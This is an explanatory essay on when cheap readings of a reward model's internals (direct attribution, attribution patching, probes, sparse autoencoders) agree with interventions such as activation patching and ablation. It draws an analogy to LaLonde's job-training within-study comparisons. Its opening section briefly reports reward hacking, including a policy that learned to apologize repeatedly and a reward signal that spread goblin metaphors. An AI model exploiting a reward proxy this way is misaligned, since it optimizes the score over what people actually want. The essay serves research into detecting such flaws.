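# When observational interpretability evidence about reward models can stand in for interventions

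## Reward models, readings of their internals, and interventions

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that estimates how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and other language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model in training (the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimization procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely.

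Researchers want to know what drives a reward model's score because the score steers what the policy learns. One way to find out is to take a *reading*, which here means any value that a researcher computes for a component, a feature or a direction without altering the model's run, such as how much a component adds to the score. Observational evidence means evidence from readings. The other way is an *intervention*, which changes the input or an activation (one of the network's internal values) and recomputes the reward to see how far it moves. Readings are attractive because they take little computation, but it is hard to know when a reading matches the result that an intervention would have produced.

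### How a reward model learns, and what its errors do

The standard recipe, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in full, starts from an ordinary language model and attaches a small linear layer that outputs one number. The training data are preference pairs: two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a human judge preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that the chance of a judge preferring one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Training turns that assumption into a loss to minimize:

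L = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

Here x is the prompt, y_c the chosen response, y_r the rejected one, r the reward model's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) the function that maps any number to a probability. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the model gives that preference a probability of 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is about 2.13. Adding the same constant to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, so a reward of 7 means little on its own. When studying the internals, it therefore makes most sense to ask what makes the model score one response above another.

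Other designs include outcome reward models, which predict at each token (a word or piece of a word) whether the final answer will be correct; process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning; and generative reward models, which are language models that write out a verdict. *RubricBench* (2026) describes a shift from single-score models toward generative judges, and then toward rubrics of checkable criteria. The methods below concern single-score models, whose computation ends in one number.

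That number is only a proxy for what people want, and the policy will exploit any gap between the two, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that under heavy optimization the proxy score typically keeps rising while real quality stalls and then declines. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives an example in which a reward model had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The policy learned to apologize repeatedly, and the training run collapsed.

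A reward model's error can do harm without being large. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) distinguishes two cases. If a bad response scores higher than the best one, maximizing the score can lead to the bad response. A bad response that scores above the policy's current average but below the best response can also slow training, because the policy stalls near it.

Such errors also reach deployed models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how its models came to mention goblins and gremlins far too often. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that a reward signal used to train ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favored creature metaphors, and that this personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of all goblin mentions. A feedback loop during training also spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI removed the signal,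 but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. The practical case for examining a reward model's internals is that it could reveal such a preference before the reward is used in training.

### The residual stream and the reward head

Reward models of this kind are transformers, like nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens and holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. Each layer has two sublayers: an attention sublayer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each position separately. Each sublayer takes the current vector as input and adds its output back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularized treating the vector as a running total, called the residual stream, and most later work has adopted this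 view. At any depth, the residual stream equals the token's original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier sublayers, and a later sublayer can erase earlier material only by adding its negative.

After the last layer comes the reward head, which takes the vector h at the final token and computes

r = w·h + b

where w is a fixed weight vector of the same length as h and b is a constant. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents an open-source library for studying reward models that rests almost entirely on this formula. Because h is a sum, the head can act on each term separately:

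r = w·h_embed + Σ ( w·attn_ℓ + w·mlp_ℓ ) + b

The sum runs over the layers ℓ. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, the sum splits a score into 64 signed contributions, one per sublayer, plus one for the embedding and the constant. The same decomposition works for ordinary language models, but their final matrix has a column for every token in the vocabulary, so the analyst must first decide which tokens to compare. A reward model doesn't require this choice because it has one output and one axis, w.

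The formula has two complications. First, the network normalizes h before the head, rescaling it by a factor that depends on every component. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that normalization can be treated as a linear map if this factor is held constant. The decomposition is then exact for that run, but it does not give the score that would result if a component changed and the factor changed with it. Nadaf folds the normalization into w for analysis but leaves it in place when computing actual rewards. Second, some heads have no single w. ArmoRM, another open reward model, scores 19 objectives and mixes them with weights that depend on the prompt. For aggregate analyses, Nadaf uses the average of the 19 directions as an approximation.

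### Readings

*Direct attribution* takes the terms of that sum one at a time. For a component whose output vector is c, the reading is w·c. For a preference pair, the analyst computes this reading on both responses and subtracts the rejected response's value from the preferred one's, which gives one signed number per component, in reward units. A value of +1.5 for some MLP means that its direct contribution to the reward widens the preferred response's lead by 1.5 points. The method needs only a normal run on each response and some multiplication. It leaves out whatever a component contributes through later components, so it measures the direct effect, not the total effect.

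*Attribution patching* tries to include those later consequences. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced it as a fast approximation to activation patching, the intervention that swaps a component's activation for the one it takes on another input. The analyst runs the model on both inputs, then makes one backward pass to obtain the gradient of the output with respect to every activation, and computes for each component

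estimated change = (a_other − a_current) · ∂r/∂a

The gradient ∂r/∂a gives the rate at which the reward would change in response to a tiny change in the activation a, including effects through everything downstream. Multiplying it by the full difference between the two activations assumes that this rate is constant between them. The formula predicts the effect of a patch from unmodified runs, so the method is not an intervention, although its name suggests one.

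Two forward passes and one backward pass yield estimates for all components together. For GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 48 layers, and a 100-token prompt, Nanda estimated that this takes roughly 30,000 times less computation than patching each attention head at each position separately. Nanda proposed using the estimates to shortlist the highest-scoring components for actual patching, not as a replacement for it. For that purpose, missing an important component is worse than including an unimportant one.

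A *linear probe* starts from a property of the text instead of a component. To test whether a reward model registers flattery, one collects the activations at some layer for flattering and for honest responses, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier yields an accuracy on fresh examples and a direction in activation space along which the sets differ. Ferrando and colleagues stress that an accurate probe shows only a correlation between the activations and the label, since the network may carry the information without using it. In a reward model, one can also check whether the direction points the same way as w, though this is still a reading of the model's internals rather than an intervention. Nadaf does so for concepts such as agreement and verbosity, extracting each direction as the average difference between the activations on contrasting texts and reporting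 its cosine with w, a number between −1 and 1.

The last reading uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network which learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary:

h ≈ Σ f_i d_i + b_dec

Each d_i is a fixed direction (a feature), f_i is its strength on the current input, with most strengths at zero, and b_dec is a constant vector. Researchers hope that individual features match properties a person can name. Applying the reward head to this sum gives each feature a contribution of f_i (w·d_i), where w·d_i is the feature's *alignment* with the head. The alignment is the same for every response, and once the autoencoder is trained, it can be computed without running the reward model. The reconstruction loses some information, so the contributions add up to the reward only approximately. For a feature from an earlier layer, the alignment again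 covers only the direct route.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) removes that last restriction by changing the model. It discards the layers above the autoencoder and trains a new linear head on the feature strengths, so the features can affect the score only through that head. Most reward models do not have this structure, and an analyst who wants to study one has to work with the structure it already has.

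### Interventions and what they cost

*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) describes *activation patching* as a procedure with three runs. The first is a clean run on the input of interest, and the second is a corrupted run on a contrasting input. The third repeats the clean run but replaces one component's activation with its activation from the corrupted run. All later components then recompute their outputs with this change, and the difference in the final output measures the effect of the swap. In Judea Pearl's notation, this is a *do* operation because the experimenter sets a variable to a value instead of waiting to observe it at that value.

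A preference pair supplies both inputs. In the *noising* form, the experimenter runs the model on the preferred response and inserts an activation from the dispreferred one. If the score drops, the component's original activation was necessary for the high score. In the *denoising* form, the experimenter inserts an activation from the preferred response into the run on the dispreferred one. A rise in the score suggests that this activation is sufficient to transfer the advantage. Nanda considers sufficiency much stronger evidence than necessity, though both forms are common.

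Preference pairs are less closely matched than the pairs for which researchers developed activation patching. Nanda's example uses two sentences about John and Mary that differ in a single name, so any effect of a patch must come from that name. The two responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt but may differ in content, tone and length at once. When the lengths differ, Nadaf's library copies activations only at the positions that both texts have, which can mean replacing one word's vector with that of an unrelated word.

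*Ablation* removes a component's contribution without needing a second response. The experimenter replaces the component's activation with zeros, its average over many inputs, or a noisy version. Ferrando and colleagues caution that zeros and noise can produce an off-distribution activation, one unlike any the model produces on ordinary inputs, and the experiment may then provide little evidence about how the model normally works.

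*Adding a direction* tests a concept instead of a component. The experimenter adds αv, a multiple of a vector v such as the direction for agreement, to the residual stream and records the new reward. Nadaf repeats this for six values of α between −2 and 2 and reports the slope, in reward points per unit of α.

*Rewriting the input* changes the text and leaves the network as it is. The library includes pairs of responses meant to differ in only one respect, such as the same content at three or four times the length, or in an authoritative tone instead of a hedged one. The difference in score is the effect of that change if the rewrite altered nothing else, which is hard to guarantee with natural language. This method also doesn't show which component of the network is responsible.

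Nadaf reports running times for the Skywork model on a single A100 GPU. Direct attribution takes about 10 seconds per preference pair, while noising all 64 sublayers takes about 30 minutes. For Nadaf's evaluation set of about 695 pairs, attribution would take about two hours and full patching about two weeks. Some of that gap is probably due to engineering. Thirty minutes for 64 patches is 28 seconds each, but another tool in the same library finishes two complete runs in about 5 seconds, and at that speed 64 runs would take under three minutes. Even with better code, patching would still need another run for every component, so testing single attention heads or neurons would take thousands of runs per pair. Direct attribution and attribution patching would need the same few passes as before. Sparse autoencoders are the slow exception among the readings, because training one takes 8 to 24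 hours per layer before it can produce the first alignment.

### Confounders, experiments and within-study comparisons

Economists and statisticians have long faced the same choice between a cheap estimate from observational data and an expensive experiment. Suppose people who took a job-training course earn more afterwards than people who did not. The course may have helped them, or the people who signed up may have been more motivated and would have earned more anyway. In that case, motivation is a *confounder*, something that influences both who gets the treatment and how they fare, and so creates an association that the treatment did not cause.

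A feature in a reward model can correlate with the reward without affecting it. For example, a feature might be active mostly on long responses, and long responses might score well for reasons unrelated to the feature. Across a thousand responses, the feature's activation would correlate closely with the reward, but switching the feature off would not change the reward. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a similar problem with refusals. The activations at some layer may accurately predict whether a language model will refuse a request, but a concept encoded in an earlier layer may cause both the activations and the refusal. Observation alone cannot distinguish this from a case where the activations themselves cause the refusal.

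A *randomized experiment* deals with confounders by assigning the treatment by lottery. Motivated people then end up in both groups about equally often, as do people who differ in ways nobody measured, so any difference in later earnings beyond chance is due to the course. But experiments are slow, expensive, and sometimes impossible, so most evaluations use nonexperimental methods, which compare people who happened to take the course with people who did not and adjust for recorded differences.

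A *within-study comparison* tests how far one can trust those adjustments. Steiner and Wong (2018) define it, in *Assessing Correspondence Between Experimental and Nonexperimental Estimates in Within-Study Comparisons*, as a study that compares a nonexperimental design's estimate of an effect with an experimental benchmark, the result of a well-designed randomized trial on the same target population. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, trace the influence of one such test, which the economist Robert LaLonde published in 1986. LaLonde took the trained group from a randomized job-training experiment, replaced its control group with people from national surveys, and checked whether the usual statistical methods could recover the experimental result. Researchers have since run such comparisons in other fields. According to *Empirical Evaluations of Non-Experimental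 Methods*, a University of Virginia research project on these designs, the aim is to learn whether, and in what contexts, a nonexperimental method can reproduce the benchmark.

A researcher who attributes a reward to 64 sublayers and then patches the same 64 is running a within-study comparison, with the reading as the nonexperimental estimate and the patch as the benchmark. In one way this benchmark is much better than any economists have, because they can't observe the same person both taking a course and not taking it, and so need large groups and random assignment. A reward model can process the same response with and without a change, and nothing else differs between the runs. This gives the exact effect of that change on that response in seconds or minutes, so a researcher can nearly always check at least a few cases.

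The analogy fits some readings better than others. Probes, and correlations between a feature's strength and the reward, are nonexperimental estimates in the economists' sense, because they rest on associations across many cases and confounders can distort them. Direct attribution is an exact calculation on a single run, with no sample and no confounder. If it disagrees with a patch, the more likely reason is that the two measure different quantities. Economists call the quantity an estimate is meant to recover its *estimand*, and their comparisons are informative only when both methods have the same estimand.

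## Why a reading and an intervention can give different answers

Direct attribution and activation patching can give different numbers for the same component even when both are run correctly, because they measure different quantities. Attribution patching estimates the same quantity that activation patching measures, but it does so from a gradient, so the estimate can be far off when the reward doesn't change in proportion to the activation.

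### Direct and total effects

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, explains the difference between total and direct effects with the example of a birth-control pill. The pill may cause blood clots by acting on the body, but it also prevents pregnancy, which also causes clots. The pill's *total effect* includes both routes. Its *direct effect* is the change in clots from taking the pill if pregnancy stayed as it would have been without it. The pill could directly increase clots while reducing them overall.

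Write Y(x) for the outcome when someone sets X to x, x* for the reference value of X, and Z for everything that lies between X and Y. Then

total effect = Y(x) − Y(x*)

direct effect = Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*)

In the second line, Z keeps the value it had under x*. Pearl calls this the natural direct effect, to distinguish it from the controlled direct effect, where the experimenter picks the value of Z. The two can differ. For example, a patient might take aspirin only when on a certain drug, and for this patient the drug might work only with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect on the patient is zero, because without the drug the patient takes no aspirin, but its controlled direct effect with aspirin supplied is positive. In a linear system the two effects are equal, because the direct effect is the same whatever values the other variables have.

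McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, carried these definitions over to transformers. Suppose a component's output changes from c to c′ while every other component keeps its output and the final normalization factor stays fixed. The head adds up contributions, so the reward changes by

direct effect = w·(c′ − c)

where w has absorbed the fixed normalization factor. Setting c′ to zero gives −w·c, which is the direct attribution with its sign reversed. Direct attribution therefore recovers its own estimand exactly. It doesn't matter at what values the other components stay, because the head only adds.

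A patch or an ablation lets the later components respond:

total effect = w·(c′ − c) + Σ w·(c_j′ − c_j) + change due to normalization

The sum runs over all later components j, and c_j′ is what component j writes after the change. Direct attribution leaves out the last two terms, which may be nearly the whole effect for a component in the first layer. The last MLP has no later components, so the sum is empty and the reading and the intervention can differ only through normalization. If they disagree widely for that MLP, the likely cause is a difference in set-up, such as patching different token positions.

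McGrath and colleagues expected a layer's total effect, measured by ablation, to be larger than its direct effect, since removing a layer destroys its direct contribution and might also break something downstream. They compared the two effects for every layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect was larger for most prompts and layers, but early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. Outside the late layers, the two effects were poorly correlated. In reward models, Nadaf found average rank correlations of −0.256 and −0.027 between attribution and patching.

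### A three-component example

Suppose a reward model has three components, E, A and B, and no normalization. On one input, E writes e = 1 in a direction that the reward head doesn't read. A reads e and writes a = 2e along the head's direction. B reads e and a, and writes b = max(0, 1.5e − a) along the same direction as A. The reward is a + b. On this input, a = 2 and b = max(0, −0.5) = 0, so the reward is 2.

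| Component | Direct attribution | Gradient estimate of the drop | Actual drop when ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating E sets everything after it to zero, so the reward falls by 2. Direct attribution assigns E zero because E writes nothing that the head can use. The gradient estimate is correct because it includes E's effect through A.

Both readings are wrong about the effect of ablating A. When a is set to zero, B outputs max(0, 1.5) = 1.5, so the reward falls only to 1.5. At the starting point, B is off and a small change in a doesn't switch it on, so the gradient is 1. Multiplying that gradient by the full change of 2 predicts a drop of 2.

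The three attributions necessarily add up to the reward. The three ablation effects are total effects, which need not add up to it. Here they sum to 2.5, which is more than the reward, because E acts through A and removing either one removes some of the same reward.

Two interventions can also give different results. Suppose that e is 0 on a second input, so a, b and the reward are also 0. Inserting A's original output of 2 into this run (the denoising form of patching) raises the reward by 2, because B stays off. Inserting A's output of 0 into the original run (the noising form) lowers the reward by 0.5. Both are correct total effects of the same component on the same pair of inputs, but one is measured in the second run and the other in the original run. The readings match one of these effects but not the other.

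### Curvature

The gradient's error for A is a case of a general problem. Let r(a) be the reward as a function of one component's activation, with everything downstream free to respond. If the activation changes by δ, a Taylor expansion gives

r(a + δ) − r(a) = ∇r·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + R

Here ∇r is the gradient, H is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), and R is the remainder. Attribution patching keeps only the first term, so its error is the sum of the other two. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that R is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, where L₃ limits how fast the Hessian can change between a and a + δ. Halving δ halves the first term, quarters the second and divides the bound on R by eight. The gradient estimate is therefore accurate for small enough changes. But ablating a component fixes the size of δ, so an experimenter who wants to know the effect of ablation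 can't make the change smaller.

Zhang and Wang found that the error can't be judged from the component alone, for instance from how sharply a neuron's own activation function bends (its local curvature). Across three model families, the curvature of the full network was between 2 and 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimate with local curvature produced errors above 750 percent, worse than those of the uncorrected estimate. The error depends on how the rest of the network reacts to the changed activation. Their reliability score, which compares the Hessian term with the gradient estimate, therefore uses the full network's curvature.

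Adding the Hessian term takes one more backward pass and improves the estimate when the curvature at the starting point is typical of the whole path. It doesn't change the estimate in the example, because the reward as a function of a has slope 1 above a = 1.5 and is flat below it, so the second derivative at a = 2 is zero. The bound on R doesn't apply either, because it assumes a smooth function. Large language models mostly use smooth activation functions, but rounding off the corner at 1.5 would barely change the second derivative at 2.

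The correction can also overshoot. On one task in Pythia-410M, a small language model, it raised Zhang and Wang's measure of error on the five most important components from 22 to 47 percent, because the change in activation was too large for the expansion. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting at each reduced the error to 18 percent. Steps would also help in the example. With ten steps of 0.2 and a new gradient at the start of each, the slope is 1 at a = 2, 1.8 and 1.6 and zero after that, so the estimated drop is 0.6, close to the true 0.5. However, nine of those ten gradients come from activations that the unmodified model never produced on this input, so the analyst is now intervening and the estimate is no longer a reading.

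Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, describe two ways a gradient can miss an important component altogether, one of which is saturation. Attention weights come from a softmax, which is nearly flat when a head already puts almost all its attention on one token. A slight change to the head's query then barely changes the weights, so the gradient is close to zero, but substituting the query from another input might move the attention to a different token. They address this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for later steps.

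The other failure is cancellation. Suppose a component's direct effect is +10 and its indirect effect, through later components, is −9.5, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 5 percent, the estimate becomes 10 − 9.975, or 0.025, a twentieth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute results, so that the direct and indirect effects don't always cancel. In one of their tests, two of the three worst misses that this fixed were components with direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects. The third component had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects can't explain why it was missed. Either failure can keep an important component off a shortlist for patching.

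### Compensation by later components

In the example, B makes up for most of the loss of A. Researchers call this *self-repair*. They first noticed it in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". Three attention heads copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57, because eight other heads take over.

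McGrath and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger model and called it the Hydra effect. When they replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late MLPs normally lowered the score of the model's top answer, and they lowered it less once the output of the layer promoting that answer was replaced. Together, the two responses made up for about 70 percent of the loss in the middle layers. The model had trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, which an earlier theory had proposed as the source of redundancy in models.

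*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) tests single attention heads on ordinary text and defines self-repair as the change in the output minus the change in the head's direct effect. For A in the example, that is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5. Heads in the later layers of many models showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next, and on some tokens removing a helpful head improved the output. No fixed correction, such as cutting every direct attribution by 70 percent, would therefore turn direct attributions into ablation effects.

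Part of this repair involves no component at all. Ablating a component usually shortens the residual stream, and the normalization then scales up everything that is left. If S and S′ are the normalization factors before and after, Rushing and Nanda's formula, put in terms of reward, is

Δr = (S/S′ − 1)·r + (S/S′)·Δd

where r is the reward without the head's constant and Δd is the change in the component's direct effect. Suppose r is 10, the component contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The reward changes by 0.2 − 0.51, or −0.31, so a 2 percent change in scale has hidden more than a third of the loss. In a reward model the same term can work the other way. Training leaves the zero point of the score arbitrary, so r may well be negative, and with r at −10 the same ablation would cost 0.71.

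Whether a gradient correctly predicts the effect of an ablation depends heavily on whether a later component was already responding in the normal run or switches on only after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda give a simple example in which it was already responding. An early component adds x to the output, and a later one reads it and subtracts 0.7x. Ablating the early component removes both contributions, so the output falls by only 0.3x. Direct attribution gives x, but the gradient correctly gives 0.3x because the later component's response is proportional and already present in the normal run.

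If B in the worked example instead writes b = 0.75(2e − a), without the threshold, it still writes 0 on the original input, and every ablation gives the same result as before: 2 for E, 0.5 for A and 0 for B. But the gradient of the reward with respect to a is now 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and multiplying it by 2 gives 0.5, which matches the ablation of A. So compensation always makes direct attribution differ from ablation, but it makes the gradient estimate wrong only when the compensation is nonlinear.

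Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give evidence that much of a network's response to an ablation is close to linear. They studied four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the verdict. The researchers moved the activation of those neurons in steps between its value on a true statement and its value on the matching false one, and measured how much later parts of the network contributed at each step. Of 81 later parts, 68 responded roughly in a straight line, and 52 of these worked against the main neurons. Lines fitted to three steps predicted the steps in between with a typical error of 9 percent of the response range. On this account, the later parts were already opposing the main neurons in the normal run, and the ablation removes what they opposed.

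If compensation in reward models is mostly of this kind, gradient estimates should capture it, but there are reasons for caution. Ahmad and colleagues chose the later parts because their weights pointed to words for truth or falsehood, so 68 of 81 is not a rate for components in general. The linear relationship also stopped holding beyond the range of natural activations, and setting an activation to zero can land outside that range. Findings on normalization differ too. Rushing and Nanda found that it made up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, a figure they treat as rough, while Ahmad and colleagues attribute to it at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they checked. Rushing and Nanda removed whole heads, whereas Ahmad and colleagues changed single neurons, which probably affects the length of the residual stream less.

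### Removing several components at once

Ablating A and B together lowers the reward by 2, though ablating them separately lowers it by 0.5 and by nothing. The missing 1.5 is an *interaction*, the part of a joint effect that the separate effects don't contain:

interaction(A, B) = effect(A and B) − effect(A) − effect(B) = 2 − 0.5 − 0 = 1.5

With more components, there are also interaction terms for every group of three, four, and so on. Interactions appear in the Taylor expansion too. Changing components i and j together adds terms of the form δ_iᵀH_ijδ_j, which a sum of separate estimates omits even after second-order correction. These interactions can be large. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found that removing the three main heads along with their backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate removals.

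They also prove that some backups can't be detected by examining components one at a time. If the example also includes a component N that could write along the head's direction but always writes zero, then N and B have the same output (0), gradient (1) and effect when ablated (0). Any score that depends only on these three values must be the same for both, although B supports most of the reward once A is gone and N supports none. Patching each component individually would not reveal the difference either, because the ablation effect is one of the three values.

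Ablating B again after removing A does reveal its backup role. B's effect grows from 0 to 1.5, while N's stays at 0. Gong and colleagues show that this growth equals the sum of all the interactions that link a component to the removed set, so the analyst doesn't need to calculate each one. When they ranked heads in GPT-2 small by this growth, they scored 0.941, where 1 means that every known backup outranks every other head and 0.5 is chance. The best method that looked only at the intact model scored 0.665. However, the analyst has to know which components to remove first. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40.

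This result fits Ahmad and colleagues' finding better than it first appears to. A backup that responds linearly can contribute nothing in the normal run and so get a low score, but the gradient of the component it backs up already includes its response. Only a backup with a threshold, like the original B, shows up in neither its own score nor that gradient.

Adding up readings over a group of components therefore needs its own justification. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks attention heads by their individual attributions and also sums these over groups of heads, but does not assume that the sum equals the effect of patching those heads together. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) uses attribution patching to select heads in a 70-billion-parameter language model, then removes growing sets of them in a second experiment to measure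 the effect on behavior. The same caution applies to a reward model that scores flattery highly through several parallel routes, because each route could look harmless when tested alone.

### How far the analogy with economics goes

Economists are familiar with the difference between direct and total effects. Das, Dercon and colleagues (2013) studied grants to schools in India and Zambia. Test scores rose when the grants came as a surprise, but grants that families expected had no effect, most likely because those families cut their own spending on education. A government that wants to know what a grant program will achieve needs the total effect, which includes how families respond, while a researcher studying how school supplies affect learning needs the direct effect, with family spending unchanged. Both are valid, but using one in place of the other would be a mistake even with perfect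 data.

A randomized trial gives the total effect without further work, because people go on responding as they normally would. The natural direct effect is much harder to get, since it depends on what the same person would have done under both conditions. In a reward model, by contrast, the direct effect is easier to get than the total effect.

An economist who compares people who took a job training program with people who didn't worries most about differences nobody recorded, such as motivation. McGrath and colleagues point out that a researcher doing causal analysis of a network is in nearly the opposite position, because they know the full mechanism, including every weight, and can read every variable at once. A hidden common cause is therefore a concern for associations across many responses, but not for a calculation on a single run.

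For a single input, the two main problems are the wrong estimand and nonlinearity. Joshi and colleagues describe the first as a gap between the quantity a claim is about and the quantity the method identifies. They examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. For example, direct attribution can establish that an MLP directly contributes 5 points to the reward, but not that the reward depends on the MLP for 5 points, because that is a claim about what would happen without the MLP.

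The second problem comes from extending a result from small changes to a large one. Calling it "confounding through nonlinearity" is misleading for a single input, because adjusting for the common cause or randomizing removes confounding but doesn't fix this error. In the example, E is a common cause of A and B and its value is known exactly, yet the gradient estimate for A is still wrong. If an experimenter moved a up or down by 0.1 at random, thousands of times, and measured the reward, they would find a slope of 1, free of any confounding. That slope would still predict a drop of 2 for an ablation that lowers the reward by only 0.5. Someone would make the same error in economics by using a trial of a small subsidy to predict the effect of one twenty times as large.

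When the evidence comes from many responses, nonlinearity can leave confounding in place after an adjustment. For example, if reward rises with length along a curve and the analyst adjusts for length with a straight line, some of length's influence remains and may look like the effect of a feature.

Because the mechanism is fully known, everything a patch would show follows from the weights and the input, so a good enough reading could in principle predict it without an intervention. But predicting the effect of removing A requires knowing what B writes when a is 0, which means evaluating B at a = 0. Predicting every possible change to every component requires doing this for all later components and all their combinations, which amounts to rerunning the model. A reading saves computation only by leaving out some of that work, and it will be wrong wherever the omitted part matters.

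Researchers rarely need to run every intervention, though, and some shortcuts work in a useful range of cases. Ahmad and colleagues used the weights alone to predict roughly which later parts of the model would respond most strongly to the main neurons. Their weight-based measure had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with the measured response, depending on the model. The measure ranks responses by strength but doesn't give their direction, so it can suggest where to look for compensation but can't predict the reward after an ablation.

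The amount of compute an exact answer takes also depends on where the component is. For the last MLP of a reward model, rerunning the rest of the model means subtracting one vector, normalizing again and applying the head. This is hardly more work than direct attribution, and it includes the normalization effect that direct attribution leaves out. For a component in the first layer, rerunning the rest of the model takes almost a complete forward pass.

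## The job-training studies that tested nonexperimental estimates

The 1986 job-training comparison was based on the National Supported Work Demonstration, an experiment that gave temporary work to people with very poor job prospects: women who had long been on welfare, former drug addicts, former offenders and high-school dropouts. The Manpower Demonstration Research Corporation ran it at ten sites in the United States in the mid-1970s and randomly assigned 6,616 qualified applicants to a treatment or control group. People in the treatment group were guaranteed a job for 9 to 18 months and worked in small crews with a counselor. The control group got no help from the program.

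In *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, LaLonde (1986) used participants whose earnings were recorded before and after the program. In 1975, the 297 trained men and the 425 controls had similar average earnings, $3,066 and $3,027. In 1978, the trained men averaged $5,976 and the controls $5,090, so the experimental benchmark for men is $886 a year. For women, whose earnings LaLonde compared in 1979, it is $851. The standard errors are $476 for men and $307 for women, so even the benchmarks are rough.

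### Survey respondents in place of the controls

LaLonde replaced the controls with men from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID), which follows American households over many years, and the Current Population Survey (CPS), matched to Social Security earnings records. The survey men were older, better educated and far more likely to be married than the trainees. In 1975 they earned $19,056 (PSID) and $13,650 (CPS). The table gives the effect on yearly earnings estimated with the largest comparison group from each survey.

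| Method | Men, PSID | Men, CPS | Women, PSID | Women, CPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in average earnings | −$15,578 | −$8,870 | −$3,357 | −$3,363 |
| Adjusted for age, schooling and race | −$8,067 | −$4,416 | −$2,143 | −$2,650 |
| Difference in earnings growth | $425 | $1,714 | $3,097 | $3,578 |
| Adjusted for all recorded variables, including earlier earnings | −$1,228 | −$805 | $2,097 | $1,041 |
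| Experiment | $886 | $886 | $851 | $851 |

An economist who used the nonexperimental comparison groups and adjusted for every recorded variable would have concluded that the program reduced men's earnings. With the experimental control group, the same methods gave estimated gains of $662 to $897 for men and $833 to $883 for women. The error therefore came from the comparison groups, not the calculations.

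Comparing growth in earnings removes any fixed gap between two groups, and for men this method came closest to the benchmark. LaLonde argued that an economist would still have had good reason to reject it. People tend to enter training after their earnings have dropped, so their earnings would have recovered somewhat without training. The trainees were also younger than the survey men, and young people's earnings grow faster. Adjusting for age changed the two estimates for men from $425 and $1,714 to −$749 and $195.

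One estimate for women matched the benchmark by luck. Using 173 PSID women who had received welfare in 1975, and adjusting for age, schooling and race, LaLonde estimated an effect of $870, which was $19 from the benchmark. But the same adjustment left a gap of about $1,500 between the two groups' earnings in 1975, before the training. Since it had not made the groups comparable before the program, there was no good reason to trust its estimate of the program's effect.

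LaLonde also tried a two-step method devised by the economist James Heckman. It models who enters the program and uses the result to correct for unrecorded differences such as motivation. The estimates were usually closer to the benchmarks, but they ranged from −$1,333 to $213 for men and from $439 to $1,747 for women. They depended on the comparison group and the analyst's choice of variables that affect participation but not earnings.

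### Testing the estimators first

Heckman and Hotz (1989), in *Choosing among alternative nonexperimental methods for estimating the impact of social programs*, objected that the pessimists had no systematic way to choose among competing estimators. They proposed simple specification tests. One test applies an estimator to earnings from before the program and rejects the estimator if it shows an effect. Heckman and Hotz found that such tests eliminated the estimators that disagreed with the experiment in the Supported Work data. Heckman, Hotz and Dabós (1987) had already made an optimistic case for nonexperimental methods in *Do We Need Experimental Data To Evaluate the Impact of Manpower Training*.

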